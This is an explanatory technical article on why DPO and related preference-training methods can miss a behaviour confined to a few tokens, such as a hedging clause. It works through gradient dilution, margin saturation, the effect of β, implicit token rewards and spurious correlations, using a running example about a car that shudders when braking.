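# Why sequence-level preference training can miss a behaviour that occupies few tokens

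## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and a six-token example

Preference training is a late stage in developing a language model. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which response in each pair is better, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write responses like the better ones. Each judgement applies to a whole response, but the behaviour the developer wants may occupy only a single clause, such as one in which the model admits that it is unsure. Training can go well by its own measure and the model can still leave out that clause. An intuitive explanation is that a behaviour confined to so few words has little influence on a judgement of hundreds of them.

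Language models build text from tokens, which are words and word fragments. A localised behaviour is one that appears in a small share of a response's tokens. The clearest example is a hedge, and others are a single fact in a summary, the field that labels a complaint as urgent in a structured record, and the one invalid step in an otherwise sound proof. Behaviour tokens are the tokens in which the behaviour appears, and other tokens are the rest of the response.

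### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of numbers below one are too small to handle comfortably, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

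$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $\pi$ the model. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 1 contributes 0 to the sum, one of probability 0.6 contributes −0.51, and one of probability 0.02 contributes −3.91.

Each token contributes one term to this sum, and the formula weights all the terms equally. But each probability depends on the earlier tokens, so changing a word early in a sentence changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

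### From a preference to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators, reward models (models trained to score responses) and other scoring systems as possible sources of the label. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, takes its labels from GPT-4. Whatever the source, the label is a single bit of information that records which response won, but not why it won or which part of the text made the difference.

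To learn from such labels, a training method needs a rule that connects hidden quality to observed choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It supposes that each response has a numerical score $r$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

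$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

The older way of using this rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. The developer first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged the two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that, at the best solution to the second stage, the score can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it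 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and no separate reward model is needed.

The resulting method, DPO, measures everything against a reference model: a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just before preference training begins. The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means that training has made the response more likely, and a negative one means the reverse. Since log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so are log-ratios. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, multiplied by a constant β:

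$$m = \beta \, \big( \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) \big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this expression $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response $y$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

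and the training procedure averages it over all pairs. At the first step the two models are identical, every log-ratio is zero, and the loss is 0.693 (the logarithm of 2). At a margin of 2 the loss has fallen to 0.127, and at a margin of 4 to 0.018.

The constant β comes from the penalty on drift in the older method. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on preference training, that a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference and a small one lets it move away. This is because the margin is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO code, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20, so the odds between the responses must shift by a factor of almost 500 million. With β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, the same margin requires a difference of 4, a factor of about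 55.

Two other methods matter for localised behaviours. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) introduces odds ratio preference optimisation, which trains a model to imitate the chosen response and penalises the odds of the rejected one, without using a reference model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to produce in one attempt the kind of response that a reward model would pick out of n attempts.

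All of these remain in use. Lambert lists several model families from the second half of 2025 whose developers used DPO or a close relative, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3. He considers DPO a route to a solid model, but says most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that reach higher peak performance. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, ORPO and several other losses on preference pairs for a mental-health support chatbot. To build the pairs, they took the chatbot's lowest-scoring turns, sampled alternatives, and paired the candidate with the highest predicted value against the one with the lowest. The scores came from a model trained to predict what users would do next, and no person compared the two candidates in a pair.

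### Which tokens earned the judgement

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a sequence were responsible for an outcome or, for a preference pair, which tokens led to the judgement. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on the problem in reinforcement learning, where a model may receive a single reward, such as "correct" or "incorrect", for a very long piece of text. Zhang puts a typical response in early preference training at about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on competition mathematics. A six-token behaviour would make up 1.2% of the first and less than 0.03% of the second.

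Zhang also defines credit more strictly than "looks important". The credit of a token, or of a longer unit such as a clause, is the expected difference in outcome between using it and using a stated alternative, with everything before it held fixed and everything after it produced by the same procedure. For a hedge, this would mean replacing it with a claim of certainty, generating the rest of the answer by the same procedure, and having the judge evaluate the result. An ordinary preference pair does not provide this comparison, because its two responses usually differ in many places.

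DPO has no separate mechanism for the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey, describes DPO as rewarding the response as a whole and leaving credit assignment among tokens implicit. However, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) proved in *From r to Q* that DPO can in principle represent any reward that varies from token to token, provided that the two responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. To look for signs of this in practice, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. When they computed β times the log-ratio for each token, the values at the planted errors stood out, while those at the remaining tokens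 stayed much the same.

This result counts against any claim that training on whole-response labels can never single out a few tokens. However, the authors call it qualitative, and it rests on a handful of examples rather than a measured rate. The researchers also supplied the text containing the errors, so they tested how the trained model scores a summary, and a model that scores an error low may still write one. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on turning questions into database queries, applies the same token-by-token decomposition to structured output, but it relies on the earlier work for the claim that DPO directs reward to the key tokens "to some extent".

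### The running example

Suppose a user asks why a car shudders when braking. The developer wants answers of about 200 tokens that state moderate confidence in the diagnosis. The chosen response names a warped brake disc and adds "though I am only fairly sure". The rejected response gives the same diagnosis and adds "and there is no doubt whatsoever". If each word counts as one token, both clauses are six tokens long.

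Before training, the model gives each of the six wanted tokens a probability of 0.02. The other 194 tokens of the chosen response have a geometric mean probability of 0.6, so each contributes log 0.6 on average. β is 0.1.

| Part of the chosen response | Tokens | Probability per token | Log-probability per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens | 6 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −23.5 |
| Other tokens | 194 | 0.6 | −0.51 | −99.1 |
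| Whole response | 200 | | −0.61 | −122.6 |

The behaviour tokens make up 3% of the response but about 19% of its negative log-probability, because each is far less likely than the tokens around it. The example doesn't need a starting probability for the rejected clause, because the margin depends only on how much training changes each response's log-probability relative to the reference model.

Suppose training raises the probability of each of the six tokens from 0.02 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The model would then write the clause about 53% of the time when it reaches that point in the answer. The log-ratio of the chosen response would be six times the logarithm of 45, or 22.8, and the margin would be 2.28. The loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.097. Because no probability can exceed 1, the six tokens can raise the margin to at most 2.35. Any further increase has to come from other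 tokens or from the rejected response.

Equal probabilities within the clause are an unrealistic simplification. They imply that the untrained model would write this clause about once in 16 billion attempts. In real text, most of the uncertainty sits at the decision token, where the model commits to the behaviour or to its alternative. Here that is roughly the word "though". Once the model has written it, the rest of the hedge usually becomes likely. If "though" keeps its probability of 0.02 and each of the five words after it has a probability of 0.9 (an invented but more plausible figure), the untrained model already writes the clause about once in 85 attempts. The clause's log-probability is then −4.4 instead of −23.5, and the decision token accounts for nearly nine tenths of that. The maximum margin also falls. A model that learned this version of the chosen clause perfectly, and changed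 in no other way, would reach a margin of 0.44 and a loss of 0.50.

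## How DPO spreads one preference over every token

The running example compares a model before and after training. Training changes the model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction of each step. For each adjustable parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Each step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. Writing out the gradient token by token shows how a judgement about a whole answer affects the six words of a hedge, and what else it affects.

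### One multiplier for the whole pair

The DPO loss depends on the model only through the margin, so its gradient has two factors. One is the slope of the loss as the margin grows, which for $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The other is the gradient of the margin itself. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities drop out, and this factor is β times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, and so is its gradient:

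$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

The same factor, βσ(−m), multiplies every term in both sums, so "though", the word that opens the hedge, gets the same factor as a comma three sentences earlier. With β at 0.1, the factor is 0.05 at the first training step, when the margin is 0, and 0.012 once the margin reaches 2. It depends only on the margin, regardless of which tokens produced it, and this causes the saturation problem described in the next section.

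*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general gradient in which each token of the rejected response has its own weight. Ordinary DPO is the special case where every weight equals 1.

Separating the behaviour tokens from the other tokens gives the direction of a training step:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\,G_B + G_O\,\big]$$

Here $G_B$ adds up the terms for the behaviour tokens of both responses. In the example, these are the six words of the hedge, with a plus sign, and the six words of certainty, with a minus sign. $G_O$ does the same for all other tokens. The formula gives $G_B$ no priority, which is the basis of the dilution claim. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the name gradient dilution for spreading an update over tokens that did not decide the preference. In its simplest form, the claim is that a behaviour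 with 3% of the tokens gets 3% of the update. That figure assumes that the terms in $G_O$ all survive the subtraction and that all tokens have terms of similar size, and neither assumption holds in general.

### What cancels between the two responses

Suppose the two answers about the shuddering car match word for word except for their clauses about confidence. Any token before those clauses follows the same prompt and the same earlier words in both answers, so the model gives it the same probability and the same gradient. That gradient enters the formula with a plus sign for one answer and a minus sign for the other, so the two copies cancel exactly. If the clause comes at the end of the answer, all 194 other tokens cancel, and the update comes entirely from the twelve words that differ. Behaviour tokens still make up 3% of the answer, but the other tokens do not dilute the update.

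Now suppose the clause opens the answer. The same 194 words then come after an admission of doubt in one response and a claim of certainty in the other. Their probabilities can differ, and so can the way each probability depends on the parameters. For example, "Have a garage measure the disc" may be more likely after a hedge than after a claim of certainty. Identical tokens after the first difference may therefore contribute to $G_O$, although much of their contribution may still cancel.

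Dilution thus depends on where the responses first differ as well as on how much they differ. Fodeh and colleagues considered pairs of JSON records that might differ in a single label. JSON is a text format full of braces, quotation marks and repeated field names. Shared punctuation before the label contributes nothing to the update. Punctuation after it can dilute the signal, but only to the extent that the changed label alters the model's predictions there. Adding up each record's gradients separately before subtracting one from the other would overstate the problem.

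In most preference pairs, the two answers were written separately and usually diverge within a few words, so very little of the gradient cancels exactly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how the total gradient varies with the difference between responses. They sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each group. The average size of the gradient was 3.3 in the most similar group, which had an edit distance of 0.57 on their scale, and 13.0 in the least similar group, which had an edit distance of 0.95.

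The larger updates from less similar responses did not consistently produce better models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate was 7.7% for the most similar group, 10.5% for the third group and 7.9% for the least similar. These figures don't measure how much of the gradient came from the features that decided the labels, and the groups may have differed in quality as well as similarity.

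### Token share and gradient share

Among the terms that do not cancel, size matters. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of a particular token, the gradient at the logits is 1 − p for that token, where p is its current probability, and minus the current probability for every other token. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p as well. As Dutulescu and colleagues note, the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) is therefore

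$$2(1-p)$$

The gradient at the logits is zero for a token with probability 1 and close to 2 for a token with probability near 0. A few low-probability tokens can dominate the sum, while high-probability tokens add very little to it, however many there are.

In the example, each of the hedge's six words has a probability of 0.02 and a logit gradient of size 1.96, so the hedge contributes 11.8 in total. If each of the 194 other tokens has a probability of 0.6, they contribute 0.8 each and 155 in total. The hedge then accounts for about 7% of the summed gradient size, more than twice its share of the tokens. If the other tokens each have a probability of 0.95, they contribute only 19.4 in total, and the hedge's share rises to about 38%.

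Both figures depend on the simplification that every other token has the same probability. In real text, some words are nearly certain and others are hard to guess, which raises the hedge's share. The figure of 0.6 was a geometric mean, and many sets of probabilities have that mean. If a tenth of the other tokens carried all the uncertainty and the rest were certain, the average log-probability would stay the same, but the hedge's share would be 23% instead of 7%.

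The second simplification, that every word in the hedge is equally probable, has the opposite effect. If "though" has a probability of 0.02 and the five later words each have 0.9, the clause has a gradient of 2.96, two thirds of it from "though". With the tokens outside the hedge at 0.6, the hedge's share of the gradient falls to 1.9%, which is below its share of the tokens. With those tokens at 0.95, it is 13%.

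| Probability of each other token | Share of tokens | Share of gradient, six equally unlikely words | Share of gradient, one unlikely decision token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 38% | 13% |

Some evidence supports the version with one unlikely word. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite rejected responses, changing only what was wrong with them, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. They found that in the rejected responses, the first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability and the tokens after it had notably higher ones. The corrected text showed a different pattern, so the evidence applies more directly to an unwanted claim of certainty than to a wanted hedge.

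The formula also shows roughly how much the gradients from identical tokens cancel after the two responses first differ. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.6 after the hedge and 0.5 after the claim of certainty. The two gradients have sizes of 0.8 and 1.0, but their difference can be as small as 0.2 because the parts that concern the word itself largely cancel. This assumes that both contexts pass changes in the logits back to the parameters in the same way, which is only roughly true.

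All these shares are measured at the logits, and two gradients of equal size there can have very different effects on the parameters once they are carried back through the layers of the network. The shares also change as training proceeds. When a token of the chosen response becomes more likely, its gradient shrinks, so a hedge that the model has learned contributes little to the update. The gradient at the logits for a token of the rejected response grows towards 2 as the token becomes less likely, because 1 − p rises.

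### How many pairs it takes to outweigh the noise

Adding up gradient sizes also ignores direction. Gradients that point the same way in every pair accumulate over training, while unrelated ones partly cancel out. Whether the model learns a behaviour with a small share of the gradient therefore depends on the number of pairs.

A rough calculation makes this concrete. Consider the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the hedge likelier. Let each of the k behaviour tokens in a pair push the parameters by g in that direction. Let each of the T other tokens also push along this direction by a typical amount s, forwards or backwards at random. Over N pairs, the behaviour tokens contribute Nkg. The variances of independent pushes add, so the other tokens leave a typical total of s√(NT). The behaviour outweighs the noise when

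$$Nkg > s\sqrt{NT}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad N > \frac{T}{k^2}\left(\frac{s}{g}\right)^2$$

The signal grows with the number of pairs and the noise only with its square root, so with enough pairs the signal from a consistent behaviour always exceeds the noise. The table shows how many pairs this takes when T is 194 and s equals g, counting only the chosen response.

| Assumption about the preference data | Pairs needed, six behaviour tokens | Pairs needed, one decision token |
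|---|---|---|
| The chosen response has the hedge in every pair | 6 | 194 |
| The chosen response has it in 60% of pairs, the rejected one in the other 40% | 135 | 4,850 |
| One pair in 43 contains the hedge, always in the chosen response | 10,000 | 359,000 |

The last row comes from the running example. If a developer samples two answers to each question, a model that writes the hedge once in 85 answers will produce it in about one pair in 43. For comparison, the UltraFeedback set that Jiang and colleagues used has 60,000 pairs.

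On these assumptions, having few behaviour tokens in a response is a modest obstacle. Even a single decision token needs only 194 pairs if the hedge separates the two responses every time. The obstacle becomes serious when the behaviour is also rare across pairs, or when the labels only loosely follow it. Halving either the share of pairs that differ in the behaviour or the labels' correlation with it quadruples the number of pairs needed. A developer who kept only the pairs with a hedge would need to sample about 8,300 pairs to get 194, instead of training on 359,000.

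The number of pairs in each training step also matters. Dutulescu and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs. If every pair in a batch differs in the hedge, the signal is almost five times the noise with six behaviour tokens, but only 0.8 times the noise with a single decision token. With a single token, many individual steps will push the hedge the wrong way, although the trend over many steps is upwards.

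Setting s equal to g is probably pessimistic, because a model has billions of parameters and the gradient of an unrelated word will mostly point in directions that don't affect the hedge. Treating the other tokens as independent is probably optimistic, though *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) offers partial support for it. The paper found that the noise in DPO's token-level log-ratios had a correlation below 0.05 even between adjacent positions. However, this was measured on log-ratios, and the gradients of neighbouring tokens could still be related.

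Independence between pairs matters more. If chosen responses are consistently longer or friendlier than rejected ones, the gradients from the tokens that make them so don't cancel across pairs. Their sum grows in proportion to N, as the hedge's gradient does, so collecting more pairs gives the hedge no advantage over them. Such a difference is a confound, and the calculation for noise doesn't apply to it.

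### A reward for every token

The gradient describes what one training step does. A separate line of theory describes what DPO has learned by the end, and it treats the writing of a response as a series of decisions, one per token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues assume that each token $y_t$ earns a reward $r_t$ and that the preference between two responses depends on their total rewards. Let $V_t$ be the value of the text before token t: the reward still to come if the model continues as well as possible, less the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $\Delta^*_t$ be the log-ratio of that token for the ideal model $\pi^*$, which is its log-probability under $\pi^*$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that

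$$\beta\,\Delta^*_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The left side is β times the log-ratio of a single token, which many authors call its implicit reward. It combines the reward for the token itself with the change the token makes to the value of the rest of the response. When these terms are summed over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the start. The starting value depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, as in the original derivation of DPO. DPO fits this sum over tokens.

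In the running example, a token's implicit reward can be far from its actual reward. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for completing the hedge, given at its last word, "sure". With the more plausible probabilities, the ideal model's implicit reward is 0.39 at "though" and 0.01 at each of the five later words, including "sure". Almost all of the increase in value happens at "though" because writing that word makes the point nearly certain.

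This is a sensible way to distribute credit, since "though" is where the model had a real choice. But it is not the only set of token rewards that fits the data. Let Φ be any function of the text so far, with a value of 0 at the end of a response. The rewards

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$$

favour exactly the same model as the original rewards, a result that Rafailov and colleagues take from work by Andrew Ng and co-authors in 1999. One could pay the point at "though" and take it back if the model wandered off into some other clause. Every completed response would earn the same total as before. Since preference labels depend only on totals, no quantity of comparisons between complete responses can distinguish one scheme from the other.

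For a localised behaviour, a token with an implicit reward near zero may still be part of what the judge valued, as "sure" is here, so a chart of implicit rewards does not show which words mattered. The existence of implicit rewards is also not evidence that DPO has found the right tokens, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model, even a badly trained one, is the ideal model for some set of token rewards.

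### Do whole-response labels need more data?

Labels on whole responses leave so much undetermined that training on them might need far more examples than training on token-level rewards. Theoretical results differ on whether it does.

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) argue for token-level rewards. They start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm developers most often use in the second stage of the older method. PPO is designed to use a reward at every step, but common open-source versions give the reward model's entire score to the last token. The tokens before it receive only the penalty for drift. Zhong and colleagues instead train a model with DPO, calculate its implicit reward for each token and use these rewards in PPO. They prove that a version of this procedure finds a nearly optimal model from a manageable number of samples.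 In experiments, their method beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of difficult questions. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and continued to improve after PPO had levelled off.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares outcome supervision, which rewards a complete attempt, with process supervision, which rewards each step. Its main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The paper concludes that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the labels.

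These results conflict less than they appear to. Zhong and colleagues took their token rewards from a DPO model trained on ordinary preferences between whole responses, with no labels for individual tokens. Redistributing the same kind of label gave an eightfold saving, which suggests that the labels contained more information than PPO was extracting. This agrees with the theorem's interpretation.

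For a short behaviour in a long response, though, the theorem's two qualifications matter a lot. The first is a factor polynomial in the number of steps, which can be large. For 200 tokens, it would be 200 if it equalled the length and 40,000 if it equalled the length squared, and a developer would notice either. The number of pairs required in the noise calculation also rises in proportion to T. The second qualification is that the data must cover the relevant choices well enough. For a hedge, that means containing enough answers with it and without it in similar circumstances, and answers sampled from a model that hedges once in 85 attempts satisfy this poorly. Theory therefore gives no reason to think that whole-response labels can't teach a localised behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary data set is large or varied enough to do so.

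### What DPO's token rewards look like in practice

Researchers can compute a trained model's implicit rewards directly, and a few have examined how these rewards are distributed across tokens. The most encouraging result comes from Reddit summaries with planted errors, where the implicit rewards on the errors differed clearly from those on the surrounding words.

Jiang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They examined a pair of responses from a held-out part of UltraFeedback, in which the user asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and wants to know which comes first. The DPO model gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of both responses. It gave lower rewards to several mistaken tokens in the rejected response, including a wrong "13", but reflected the subtler differences very little. A model trained with their own method gave higher rewards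 to important phrases such as "descending order".

This is a single pair, and the comparison favours the paper's own method. Several different sets of underlying rewards could also produce an even spread under the equation for implicit rewards, so the example supports only a limited conclusion. The paper's figures for whole responses are more solid. On held-out pairs, the DPO model gave the preferred response the higher total reward 72.2% of the time, against 73.6% for the paper's method. So a model with almost even token rewards ranked complete responses nearly as well as one with sharper rewards. For a developer training a model to hedge, good accuracy on held-out preferences is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the words that matter.

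Implicit rewards also change during training. Zhao and colleagues tracked them through a run of ordinary DPO and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on often did not have the largest rewards at the end. The ranking settled only gradually. They cite earlier work that found suspiciously large rewards on punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that these rewards reflect an early stage of training rather than a permanent flaw in DPO. If they are right, a short run may end before the rewards have concentrated on the tokens that decided the labels.

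They also found that the values are least reliable where the reference model's next-token predictions are most uncertain. Across positions, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the variability of the implicit reward over the second half of training was 0.86. The relationship was strongest for small rewards and faded for large ones. Decision tokens tend to occur where uncertainty is high, so until training has given "though" a large reward, its implicit reward is likely to be among those that fluctuate most.

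## How the margin can grow while the behaviour stays unlearned

A DPO training step multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, βσ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. This shrinking of a pair's gradient at large margins is called saturation, and it happens whatever produced the margin. It lets training concentrate on other pairs once the model clearly favours the chosen response. But the margin is a sum over all tokens, so small changes in hundreds of other tokens can make it large before the probabilities of the behaviour tokens have changed much.

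### Saturation in the running example

Suppose two people wrote the answers about the shuddering car independently, so the wording differs throughout and few gradients cancel. Suppose also that training raises the natural log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.1 and lowers that of every token in the rejected response by the same amount. Each response has 200 tokens, so the log-ratios are +20 and −20. Their difference is 40, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 4.0.

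| Quantity | Before training | After a shift of 0.1 nat per token |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 4.0 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.018 |
| Shared gradient factor σ(−m) | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Probability of a typical other token in the chosen response | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Probability of each wanted token | 0.02 | 0.022 |

A margin of 4 corresponds to a 98% chance that the chosen response wins, so by DPO's measure this pair is almost learned. But the model is barely more likely to write the hedge. In the more plausible version of the example, where only "though" is unlikely, it now writes the clause about once in 46 attempts instead of once in 85. Any further push from this pair towards the hedge is 28 times weaker than at the start.

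The off-behaviour margin is the part of the margin that comes from tokens outside the behaviour. Here the twelve words about confidence contribute 0.12 and the other 388 tokens of the two responses contribute 3.88, so the off-behaviour margin is 97% of the total. The loss does not show this split, but a developer can measure it by summing the log-ratios of each group of tokens separately.

An even shift across all tokens is a simplification, because the hedge's low starting probability gives it a larger gradient than most words. But a moderately larger shift for the hedge changes little. If its twelve words moved five times as far as the others, each wanted token would reach a probability of only 0.031 by the time the margin was 4. For the wanted tokens to reach 0.5 by then, the twelve words would have to move 3.2 nats each while the others moved less than 0.004 nats each.

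When responses are longer, the loss saturates after even smaller changes per token. At 500 tokens per response, a shift of 0.04 nat per token produces a margin of 4. At 23,000 tokens, the length of DeepSeek-R1's average answer to a competition problem, a shift of 0.0009 nat per token is enough.

*PairIT* (2026), which introduces a method for designing molecules, gives a general bound on the gradient of a pair:

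$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\| \le 2M\beta\, e^{-m}$$

Here M is a limit on the size of the gradient of either response's log-probability. The bound falls exponentially as the margin grows, and at a margin of 4 it is within 2% of the exact factor. The paper uses the bound to argue for training on matched pairs with an ordinary next-token loss, in which each edited token supplies its own signal. It claims that DPO's gradient also vanishes as the two responses become more different, but this requires assuming that the learned margin grows with the difference in quality.

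The margin can also grow almost entirely on the rejected side. A token's probability cannot rise above 1, so the 194 other tokens of the chosen response can gain at most 99 nats in total, but a rejected response can lose log-probability without limit. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of DPO with length-normalised rewards, the margin grew to about 7, and at least 96% of the growth came from rejected responses becoming less likely. The training objective included a term that held the chosen responses in place, so the rejected side's share may be smaller in ordinary DPO. Growth of this kind is a poor sign for a developer who wants hedges, because a model that has learned to avoid "and there is no doubt whatsoever" may end the answer before that phrase, without saying how confident it is.

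### What β and longer training change

A smaller β requires a larger change for the same margin. The table shows how far each token must shift, on average, for the margin in the running example to reach 4.

| β | Shift per token | Probability of each wanted token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 nat | 0.0204 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 nat | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 nat | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 1 nat | 0.054 |

Lowering β delays saturation, but if the change stays evenly spread, it also harms the rest of the text. A word with a probability of 0.6 can gain only about half a nat of log-probability, so at a β of 0.01 most of the change would have to come from making the words of the rejected response less likely, even though many of them are fine.

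β also affects the speed of training, because it multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out the consequences by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when βσ(−m) falls below a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that makes a small gradient useless, such as noise, a falling learning rate and limited training time. Training then stops when the difference between the two log-ratios reaches

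$$D^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too weak from the start to move the model away from the reference. The final difference is greatest at a β of about 4.6τ and declines at higher values. Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The model moved furthest from the reference at a β of 0.002, by 0.83 nat per token, compared with 0.54 at a β of 0.01. The fitted tolerance, τ, was about 0.0006. With that value and a β of 0.1, training would stop at a difference of 51 nats, or 0.13 nat for each of the 400 tokens in the running example, and each wanted token would end at a probability of 0.023.

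These runs used plain gradient descent. Most developers train with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. AdamW partly hides the effect of β. It should also reduce the effect of saturation when all pairs saturate together, because it enlarges steps that have become uniformly small. But it cannot restore the balance between a saturated pair and an unsaturated one in the same batch.

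The loss is a poor measure of any of this because it depends on β and the difference in log-ratios only through their product. Kruzhilov shows runs that have nearly identical loss curves even though their distances from the reference model differ several-fold.

Training for longer has diminishing returns. With plain gradient descent and a margin gradient of constant size, the time to reach a margin m is proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. Going from 0 to 8 takes about 50 times as long as going from 0 to 4. If the change remained evenly spread across tokens, the extra training would raise each wanted token's probability only from 0.022 to 0.024.

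Longer training does change how much weight each pair gets. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves, for a version of DPO with an adjustable weight on the rejected response, that the gradient concentrates on pairs with small margins as the others saturate. A pair still at margin 0 has 28 times the weight of a pair at margin 4. This could help the model learn from a hedge if the hedge is the only clue to the label in the remaining pairs. But pairs with wrong labels also keep small or negative margins, so the model may learn from those errors in a long run.

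### Why training picks up a confound

Training moves the other tokens in whatever direction separates chosen from rejected responses across the dataset, rather than shifting them evenly. That direction includes confounds, which are differences that predict the label but are not the intended behaviour. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses how DPO comes to rely on confounds, and *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) restates the analysis and builds on it.

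They consider a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, less a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Core features, such as a hedge, determine the preference. Spurious features, such as friendliness or length, do not, but may still be correlated with it. Let δ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, and v the change in the weights since training began. The margin then splits into two parts:

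$$m = \beta\,(v_c \cdot \delta_c + v_s \cdot \delta_s)$$

The subscripts stand for core and spurious. DPO's loss depends only on the sum, so either part can reduce it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the training step for this kind of model, with η as the learning rate:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta$$

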